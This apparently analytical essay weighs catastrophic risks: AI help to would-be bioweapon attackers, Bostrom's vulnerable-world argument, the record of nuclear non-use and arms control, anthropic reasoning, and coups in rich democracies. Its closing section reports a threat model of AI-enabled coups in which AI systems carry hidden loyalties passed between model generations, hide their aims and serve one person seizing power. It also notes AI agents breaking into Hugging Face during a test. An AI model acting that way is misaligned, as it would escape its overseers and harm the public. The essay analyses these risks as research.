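For deliberate attacks, Rees was counting people who could cause a disaster and Pinker was counting people who had tried. The two counts are compatible. Suppose that 100,000 people have the necessary skills and that one in ten million of them makes a serious attempt each year. That gives one attempt per century. If one attempt in five starts an epidemic, the annual risk is

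100,000 × (1 / 10,000,000) × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

If the pool of capable people grows to a million and nothing else changes, the annual risk becomes 2%. The chance of at least one epidemic in 25 years rises from about 5% to about 40%, even though the average capable person is no more malicious than before. A decade without an epidemic would still be likely, so it would be only weak evidence that the risk had not risen.

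Righetti's model works similarly but separates people by their education. He considers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. He estimates that about 89,000 people could now carry out such an attack. If AI gave another 10% of science graduates the laboratory skills and also helped with planning, that number would rise to about 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because he assumes that those with doctorates in laboratory biology are more likely to attempt an attack than the less trained people who would join them. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%.

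Whether intent would stay rare is harder to judge. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that attacks have been few mainly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people and groups would cause a catastrophe if they could. On that view, past attempts understate the number of willing attackers, since people seldom attempt what they think is impossible. Pinker's comparison with bombings is a good reply, because bombs are much easier to make and bombings are still rare. Righetti adds that most terrorists want attention for a cause, and that an infectious disease might kill their own supporters. But Rees always feared the exceptions, such as followers of the few extremist ideologies that favour mass death, and loners, who have fewer supporters to protect.

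The number of difficult steps matters too. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps and found that a well-resourced attacker was the most likely culprit, even though weaker ones were far more numerous. As the number of steps fell, the weaker attackers quickly became the more likely culprits. For example, if 100 experts each have a 90% chance of completing any step and 100,000 novices each have a 20% chance, about 53 experts and six novices would complete a six-step attack. With three steps, about 73 experts and 800 novices would.

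The example assumes that all the steps are equally hard. As Montague (2023) points out, Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged that one much harder step might overturn their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. That possibility also limits what we can learn from the millionfold fall in sequencing costs, which Tabarrok cited as a reassuring precedent. If the main obstacle was a different step, cheaper sequencing would have made little difference to the number of people capable of an attack, and we can't infer from the lack of attacks since then what would happen if that obstacle disappeared.

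### Whether AI has enlarged the pool

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work, without guidance, on five tasks that together model how researchers produce a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading mid-2025 AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

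The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

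Like Clauset's test for a decline in war, the trial could easily have missed a real change. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Two other results suggest a modest benefit. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 monitored stages, and when the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

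A 1.4-fold increase in the pool would raise the risk far less than the tenfold increase in the example above. But the trial does not rule out a larger effect. At the top of the statistical range for the main outcome, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. That gain exceeds Righetti's threshold of ten percentage points, though his threshold concerns a longer and harder task. The trial was also easier than a real attack would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. In other respects it may understate the danger. Participants could not study at home, 40% of the AI group never showed the models an image of their work, and developers have released much stronger models since. No comparable trial with 2026 models or with trained biologists seems to have appeared.

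Before the trial, experts had expected more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. If an AI model could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the figure rose to 1.5%. Most participants thought no model would match the team until after 2030. The institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

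Taken literally, the survey implied that the risk had already risen fivefold. But when the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts in virology and biosecurity around the time of the trial, their median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest from the result, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters closest, at 8% and 16%. After learning the result, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

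The samples and definitions differed somewhat between the two surveys, but the comparison suggests that the conditional forecast of 1.5% was not firm. A model's good performance on a written test turned out to be a poor predictor of how much it helps a beginner in the lab. The forecasters did regard laboratory results as informative. If a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. They expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

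Pinker would call these figures little more than "a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence", since nobody can replay history and count the epidemics. That is a good reason not to treat 0.2% and 0.3% as measurements. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because Righetti co-wrote the earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), used it in his model, and was a senior author of the trial. Much of this work is about novices and lone attackers. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes two specialists who think this focus leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

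### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned Rees's worry into a general argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck rather than care, because people generally cannot tell a ball's colour before they draw it. They also have no way to put a ball back.

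Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. They turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, which in practice limited them to states, but nobody knew this until physicists had worked it out. If anyone could have made a bomb in a kitchen from common materials, a tiny minority of destructive people would have been enough to make cities uninhabitable. Bostrom concludes that if such a technology is possible, it will probably devastate civilisation once it arrives, unless governments have become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other. For the easiest weapons, such prevention could mean surveillance of almost everyone.

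The clean record is only limited reassurance. Suppose humanity has drawn 1,000 balls and none was black. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the balls could still be black. Laplace's rule, applied repeatedly, gives about an even chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws. But both calculations treat inventions as random draws from a fixed urn, which is the weakest part of the metaphor. An invention's danger depends on what people have already invented and how they respond to the new one. A pathogen that would devastate a country with no vaccines might be containable in one that could produce a vaccine within weeks.

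The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey gives this reply some support. The experts estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic would be 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline, if AI companies also had safeguards against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If they are right, fairly ordinary regulation could remove most of the added danger without anything like universal surveillance.

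The same figures also support part of Bostrom's case, since the risk falls only if governments and companies adopt the safeguards, and Rees doubted that anyone could enforce such rules worldwide. Pinker answers that a lone attacker needs many things to go right, and that mishaps, incompetence, defections and surveillance usually derail complex plots. This is persuasive as long as attacks remain complex, but the urn argument is about a technology that would make them simple. We can't infer from the history of failed plots or from the urn metaphor whether biology will produce such a technology.

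## Nuclear weapons: decades without use and fewer nuclear states than predicted

Bostrom's main example, nuclear weapons, is also the best evidence that governments can adapt to a dangerous invention. No state has used one in war since August 1945, and far fewer states own them than American leaders of the early 1960s feared. Both facts are well established, but how much they should reassure us about another technology depends on what caused them.

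### Kennedy's forecasts

As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). In March 1963 he moved the dates back. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes him as saying at a news conference that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Later in the conference he mentioned the possibility of 25.

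| Date | Kennedy's figure | States with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7, counting India's "peaceful" test of 1974 |
| 2026 | none | 9 |

Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since 1975. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

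The official estimates behind such warnings were more careful than the speeches. They started from the countries with enough industry, reactors and money to build a bomb within about ten years, with the caveat that many of these would choose not to. The large numbers come from counting every country able to build a bomb, and Rees's argument about biology counts capability in the same way. Kennedy was also trying to prevent what he described. He wanted a treaty to limit nuclear tests, and signed one that year. If a warning helps to prevent what it predicts, it will look like a bad forecast afterwards, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

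### Why so few states built the bomb

The first obstacle was getting the material for a bomb. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope that a bomb needs, and raising that to the 90% or so typical of weapons takes a large, specialised plant. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from highly radioactive fuel. As a rule of thumb, international inspectors assume that a first bomb needs about 25 kg of the uranium isotope or 8 kg of plutonium, but few countries could make even that much quickly or in secret.

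The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five states keep their weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. The other members promised not to build any and to accept inspections, and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors track nuclear material, so a government that wants a bomb has to divert material from inspected plants or build secret ones. Iraq hid much of a weapons programme until 1991. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

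Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could probably have built them but relied on American promises of protection. South Korea and Taiwan also relied on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States used that leverage to make them abandon their weapons programmes.

None of these causes explains every case. Britain and France built bombs despite American protection, and Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, gave up its programme. Some governments may never have wanted the weapons much. We therefore can't say how many of Kennedy's 25 states each restraint stopped, though we can check whether the restraints still operate.

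Several of these restraints are weaker than they were. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. The institute's director, Karim Haggag, describes America's relationships with its allies as fraying. Germany and other European states have shown interest in nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States. Such arrangements could make Germany less likely to build its own bomb by giving it another source of protection, but the interest in them suggests that European states trust American promises less than they did.

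### Eighty-one years without use

No nuclear weapon was used in war in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the annual risk at 3/81, or about 3.7%. At that rate, the chance of at least one use in the next 25 years would be 61%, so the record is compatible with a very dangerous world. Laplace's rule gives a best guess of 1/83, or 1.2% a year.

Even these figures depend on starting the count just after the only two uses. If 1945 is included, nuclear weapons were used in one year out of 82, and Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or a 2.4% chance of use per year. One reason to exclude 1945 is that the United States had no nuclear-armed opponent to fear, but that remained true until 1949.

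To get below the bound, researchers have to add other evidence. The cryptographer Martin Hellman did this in 2008 by breaking the path to war into steps. He counted about three events in fifty years that could have started a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, one of which did, and judged that such a crisis would have a 10% to 50% chance of leading to nuclear use:

3/50 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.2% to 1% a year.

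He gave the same range for the chance that a first use would grow into full-scale war, so his estimate of the annual risk of such a war is 0.02% to 0.5%. He estimated the first two factors from a handful of events and the others by judgement.

In a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute survey, the specialists' median estimate was a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters estimated 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these are annual risks of about 0.24% and 0.05%. Both annual risks are well below 3.7%, but the historical record explains little of the difference between them.

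### What near misses add

In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a few American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he did not think a real attack would begin with so few.

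People who stress the danger point out that machines twice gave false warnings of a nuclear attack, while others think the safeguards worked both times, since military planners expect false alarms and want people to check them.

Simply counting such episodes can't settle the argument. Suppose there have been 20 near misses since 1945 and none led to nuclear use. By the rule of three, the chance that a near miss ends in use is at most about 3/20. Near misses occurred at a rate of 20/81 a year, so the bound on the annual risk is

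3/20 × 20/81 = 3/81, or 3.7%.

That is the bound we started with, and it would be the same for 100 near misses, because a longer list means more opportunities for disaster but also more evidence that each near miss is likely to end safely.

The details of each episode are more informative. The 1979 alarm is fairly reassuring because other instruments gave an independent check. The 1983 alarm is less reassuring because much depended on one officer's judgement, although his superiors would still have had to decide to launch. How reassuring an episode is also depends on whether anyone repaired the fault and whether the next crisis will have similar protections.

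The brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 also supports both readings. India attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI, and both countries took steps to avoid escalation. Their restraint is good evidence that leaders understood the danger, but it is weaker evidence about future crises. Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear forces for SIPRI, doubts that leaders will always be well informed, because some nuclear-armed states are becoming more authoritarian and their leaders may not receive accurate information in a crisis.

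### Whether our survival distorts the record

Another objection to relying on the record is that if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years without one. This observation selection effect can make an unlikely history look normal. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives the example of our ancestors. Every person alive descends from an unbroken line of organisms that lived long enough to reproduce, although any particular line was very unlikely to last so long.

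Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, applied the idea to disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance of a disaster in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people, the share with a disaster is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven. Among 1,100 planets like Earth, disaster would strike 550 and leave survivors on 55 of them, while the other 550 would escape it. Only 55 of the 605 planets with people would then have a disaster in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who relied on their own planet's record would underestimate the danger 5.5-fold. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so the researchers would place no confidence in historical estimates of events certain to extinguish humanity.

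Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation includes only planets with survivors and leaves out how many planets would have survivors at each level of risk. People would survive on most low-risk planets but few high-risk ones, so our existence is evidence that the risk is low.

The effect is clearest over several periods. Suppose Q is still 0.1, and a record of 11 periods contains one disaster, which humanity survived. We want to know whether P is 1/2 or 1/11.

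- Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times as likely if P is 1/11.
- Given survival, a record with exactly one disaster is about 3.9 times as likely if P is 1/2. This is the shadow that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by 281/3.9, or about 72 to one.

An ordinary count of disasters that ignores survival gives the same 72 to one. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one.

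Thomas adds a thought experiment about a Martian who studies Earth's geological record. She would exist whether or not life on Earth had ended, so she doesn't need to correct for her own survival, and she should treat a long record without a fatal eruption as good evidence of a low risk. A human looking at the same record has the same evidence, except that he also knows he is the human, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate. He acknowledges that a full analysis depends on contested views about how to reason when you don't know which observer you are. Someone who disagrees with him about that could still believe in some version of the anthropic shadow.

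In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong applies a simpler version of the argument to nuclear war. He asked seven people whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous, and five wrongly said no. They had noticed that anyone able to discuss the question must have survived, however dangerous the period was. But survival was more likely if the Cold War was safe, so having survived should still raise our confidence that it was safe.

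### When survival tells us little

That increase can be small. Over 81 years, the chance of no nuclear war is 44% if the annual risk is 1%, and 92% if it is 0.1%. Going 81 years without nuclear war therefore raises the odds of the lower risk relative to the higher one by a factor of only about two, although the risks differ tenfold.

We also learn nothing about a risk from surviving it if we already know how large it is. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* describes a dinner at which the guests play Russian roulette. In one version, a guest who lives can infer that the gun was empty and safely bet on it. In another, everyone knows that half the chambers of every gun are loaded, so a guest who lives has learned nothing about the next shot. We don't know the annual risk of nuclear war with that certainty, but someone confident about it from studying missiles and command systems would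 be closer to the second guest's position, and should change their mind less after another quiet decade.

Even people who accept the anthropic shadow argument should expect the effect to be small for wars that leave many survivors. Jeff Kaufman's *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* points out that we oversample peaceful histories roughly in proportion to how many more people they contain. Suppose a nuclear war during the Cold War would have left the world with half its present population. If the annual risk was 1%, only 44% of histories would be free of nuclear war, but they would hold 61% of the people. At 0.1%, they would hold 96%. Counting people instead of histories therefore lowers the likelihood ratio in favor of the smaller risk from 2.1 to 1.6. The evidence disappears entirely only if every nuclear war kills everyone.

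A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* adds that if the Cold War had been a string of lucky escapes, many histories would contain a nuclear war with survivors, and people reasoning about their place among all observers should expect to be in one of them. We are not, which is some evidence against such an extreme view of the danger.

How many people would survive a nuclear war depends on the size of the arsenals. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* agrees that the arsenals of the time, about 14,000 weapons, were very unlikely to cause extinction directly, but adds that there were more than 70,000 at the peak of the Cold War and that the world economy could now afford far more. The assumption that a nuclear war would leave many survivors therefore depends partly on arms control.

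### Arsenals after New START

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The total is still falling, which *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) attributes entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. But the number in military stockpiles, available for use, rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745. Around 4,012 of these were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, about 100 more than a year earlier, though part of that rise reflects a new estimate of Russian deployments. A chart of all warheads therefore suggests continuing disarmament while the usable arsenal grows. SIPRI expects even the total to start rising in the coming years.

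China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. If it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will still have about a quarter of the current stockpile of either Russia or the United States. In March 2026, France announced that it would increase its arsenal, and Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that checks had largely stopped three years earlier, when Russia ended inspections and data exchanges. Both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits.

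Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Trump at first called this a good idea, but later let the treaty lapse and asked for a new one that included China. WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that China refuses because its forces are so much smaller. The American argument for letting the treaty lapse was that it bound only one rival and left out Russia's shorter-range weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated it for the United States, said its whole value was predictability.

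*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

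None of this shows that a rapid build-up has begun. But the long fall from 70,000 warheads took place largely while Washington and Moscow were negotiating limits and checking each other's forces, so forecasters should not extend it into a period without either. Kristensen and Korda also point out that the treaty's declarations supplied official data on deployed forces. Without them, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the trend has reversed.

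### How much of this applies to AI

Advanced chips are the closest counterpart to fissile material. Few companies can make them, training the largest AI models takes enormous numbers of them, and the data centres that house them use too much electricity to hide easily. A government could track chips somewhat as inspectors track plutonium. The comparison fails once a model has been trained, because the model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, whereas every bomb needs its own plutonium. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States did, even with spies inside the American project, while in AISI's security tests, freely downloadable AI models are only months behind the best closed ones.

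A bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty would also be harder to reach for AI. Under the treaty, most countries gave up a weapon they had little use for and kept the right to nuclear power. A country that renounced the AI skills that help attackers would lose a valuable product as well, since the same skills help defenders. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but they have no equally dependable way to establish what a data centre is training or what the finished model could do.

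Pressure on allies has a better counterpart in AI, because countries that rely on imported chips can be threatened with losing their supply. That gives the exporting countries some power over who else builds advanced AI, but it doesn't restrain their own leading companies. Alliance guarantees carry over less well. Japan could rely on American bombs without owning any because their purpose was to deter an attack, but a country that relied on an ally's AI would give up much of the income from building its own.

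The record of non-use is the part of the nuclear case that applies least to AI. Nuclear weapons are launched only if someone orders it, and the few people who can give that order know that it might destroy their own country. AI companies, by contrast, want people to use their products all day. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, without any leader choosing to attack. The long restraint of nuclear powers is relevant to whether a government would deliberately launch a devastating AI-assisted attack on a rival that could retaliate, but it provides little evidence about accidents or systems that act without orders.

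AI could also affect whether nuclear weapons continue to go unused. Kristensen and Korda write that it is now used in many of the systems that control nuclear forces. Analysts assume that it is used mostly for supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and not for advising leaders in a crisis or deciding on launches, but secrecy makes this hard to check. If a future warning system gave an officer like Petrov less time or authority to question it, the outcome of the 1983 alarm would be a poor guide to the outcome of the next one.

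The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first bomb, when there were still only about six nuclear states. Governments had that long to negotiate partly because fissile material was hard to make. If they want similar limits on AI, they will probably have to agree on them before the most dangerous models are trained, because model files are hard to recall once thousands of people have copied them.

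## Coups in rich democracies and what AI could change

Some people fear that a president, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to take over their own country. Sceptics can answer that rich democracies almost never fall, which is one of the strongest regularities in political science. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, studied 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 and found that no democracy had collapsed in a country with an income per head above $6,055, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. That was Argentina's income per head in 1975, the year before its generals took power, and about a third of American income per head in 1990.

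Above that income level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years, and none collapsed, even in recessions. Of the 69 poorer democracies, 39 collapsed. A democracy with a per capita income below $1,000 had a 12.5% chance of ending in any given year, which implies an expected life of eight years.

Przeworski and Limongi set their threshold at the income of the richest democracy that had fallen, which partly explains why none fell above it. But luck is a poor explanation for the rest of the pattern. Democracies with incomes between $4,001 and $6,000 fell three times in 220 country-years, or about 1.4% a year. At that rate, the chance of no collapses in the 736 country-years above the threshold would be about 1 in 24,000.

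Even so, the record doesn't prove Przeworski and Limongi's claim that rich democracies are "impregnable". By the rule of three, it is compatible with an annual risk as high as 0.4% for each country. At that rate, one of thirty rich democracies would fall about every eight years. The 736 country-years are also far from independent trials, since they come from the same four decades, when many of these countries were American allies.

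Rich democracies may be safe for reasons other than their income. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* compares each country with its own past instead of with other countries, and the link between income and democracy then disappears. On this view, historical differences made some countries both rich and democratic. A forecaster could still use income as a sign of safety, but should not expect a country to become safe just by getting richer.

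### Coup attempts since 1950

Powell and Thyne introduced a list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and still update it. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes*, part of a dissertation that uses the list, reports 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded, or about one attempt per country every 25 years.

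Most of the risk is in poorer countries. Przeworski and Limongi cite research finding that, from 1950 to 1982, coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the wealthiest. Noon Post, using Powell and Thyne's data, reports that 220 of 492 coup attempts took place in Africa. It also reports that successful coups had fallen to about one a year worldwide in the decade before 2021, but that at least ten have succeeded since 2020. In late 2025, soldiers overthrew the governments of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed to overthrow Benin's, all within eight weeks, according to DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025). Powell and Thyne recorded another attempt, in Niger, on 29 August 2026. None of these countries is rich, so the new wave fits the earlier pattern.

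Coup totals depend on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, but 281 of them are conspiracies rather than attempts.

### Why plotters need other people

Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people have less reason to seize power in a rich country. Extra income matters less to people who already live well, so they gain less from taking everything. A fight for control would also destroy factories and equipment, and rich countries take longer to recover from such losses. More education also helps democracies survive, but income has a much stronger effect, even after accounting for education.

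Another explanation is that plotters need too much help. A general who wants to rule needs soldiers to occupy the parliament, officials to carry out his decrees and workers to keep the power stations running. If most of them support the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same, joining a coup is dangerous.

A coup can succeed with very few active participants. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a coup by 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, one by 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and one by ten in Ghana in 1981. These coups succeeded because others did not intervene. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, so that everyone else thinks resistance is useless.

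In South Korea, a rich democracy, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within about three hours of the declaration, the lawmakers voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, and it credited the Assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

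We can't tell from the coup data how much of the safety of rich democracies comes from soldiers refusing to take part. About half of all coup attempts succeed, so rich democracies stand out for how rarely anyone tries. Their generals may not want to rule, or they may know that their troops would refuse to help. AI could make a coup easier to attempt without making anyone want to attempt one.

### Democracies weakened by elected leaders

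The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates the world's political systems, largely from the judgements of country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* finds that 41% of people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 9% in 2005. WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports that there are now 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. About 74% of people live in the autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. India accounts for most of that rise, because it has nearly a fifth of the world's population and V-Dem moved it into the autocratic group in its 2021 report.

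Rich countries are part of the trend. Six of the ten countries that the V-Dem Institute newly lists as becoming more autocratic are in Europe and North America, including Italy and the United Kingdom. In the United States, V-Dem's measure of the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century. Staffan Lindberg, who leads the V-Dem team, told bne IntelliNews that the administration had undercut checks and balances, politicised the civil service and intimidated the judiciary (*Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*). For the first time in over fifty years, V-Dem no longer counts the United States as a liberal democracy.

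None of this is an exception to the pattern Przeworski and Limongi found, because they classify a country as either a democracy or a dictatorship. V-Dem itself reports that the quality of American elections has held steady so far. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng dispute the scale of the wider decline, arguing that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show much less of it than experts' ratings do. According to Re: Russia, Lindberg accepts that the present wave is slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century.

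Hungary is harder to fit to this pattern. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's governments rewrote the constitution and brought much of the media under friendly owners, and V-Dem classed the country as an electoral autocracy from 2018. Hungary was by then much richer than Argentina had been in 1975, so if V-Dem was right, a democracy above the income threshold had fallen without a coup. Someone who thinks a country remains a democracy as long as its government can lose an election could reasonably disagree.

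Coup counts miss power grabs by sitting leaders. *Coups and regimes* lists 13 attempts in Venezuela since 1950 and no successes. Officers did remove President Hugo Chávez in 2002, but he was back within two days. Venezuela still lost its democracy, because Chávez and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, gained control of the courts and the electoral authority after winning elections. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, from the same dissertation, uses the term "autocoup" for leaders staying in power by unconstitutional means, and studies autocoups alongside ordinary coups. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes autocoups, and Yoon's attempt, because nobody unseats the sitting executive.

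A narrow measure can therefore improve while the danger it seems to track stays the same. Suppose ten democracies fall to coups in one decade and two to elected leaders, and in a later decade two fall to coups and ten to elected leaders. Coups have dropped by 80%, but twelve democracies have fallen in each decade.

### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that coups have been rare in stable democracies. They argue that AI could remove the reason, in five steps:

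1. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders limits what a ruler can do.
2. AI may come to surpass the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and to control robots that can replace soldiers.
3. Armies, governments and companies will adopt such systems, because they fear falling behind their rivals.
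4. These systems could serve a single person.
5. That person could then seize power without winning anyone's support, even in an established democracy.

The fourth step could happen openly. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to demand that military robots obey him. Engineers might train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority when they conflict.

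A coup could also be prepared in secret. The head of an AI company might tell the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next until it reached systems the army uses. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this deception is basic and easy to detect.

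Finally, a few people might keep the strongest models for themselves. They could use these models to hack into military robots, or to design and build weapons without employing anyone who might report them.

Even partial automation could improve a plotter's chances. If a plot needs 20 officers and each has an independent 70% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them do is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. If obedient machines replace 15 of the officers, it rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Real officers watch each other and often follow whichever side seems to be winning, so the true change could be much smaller. But a plotter may need to control only a small part of the armed forces if the rest do not intervene, as in the coups in Gabon and Ghana.

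AI could also help an elected leader who never sends in troops. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack staff. With cheap AI workers, a leader could investigate every opponent's taxes while ignoring his friends', and civil servants who might have refused or told the press would no longer be doing the work. This route needs less advanced technology than an army of robots and would continue a trend V-Dem already reports.

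Davidson and colleagues also suggest that governments might raise so much money from AI companies that they would no longer need prosperous citizens to tax, as is already the case in some oil states. Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half of their income from oil. The pattern they found therefore provides little evidence about rich states whose wealth does not depend on most people's work.

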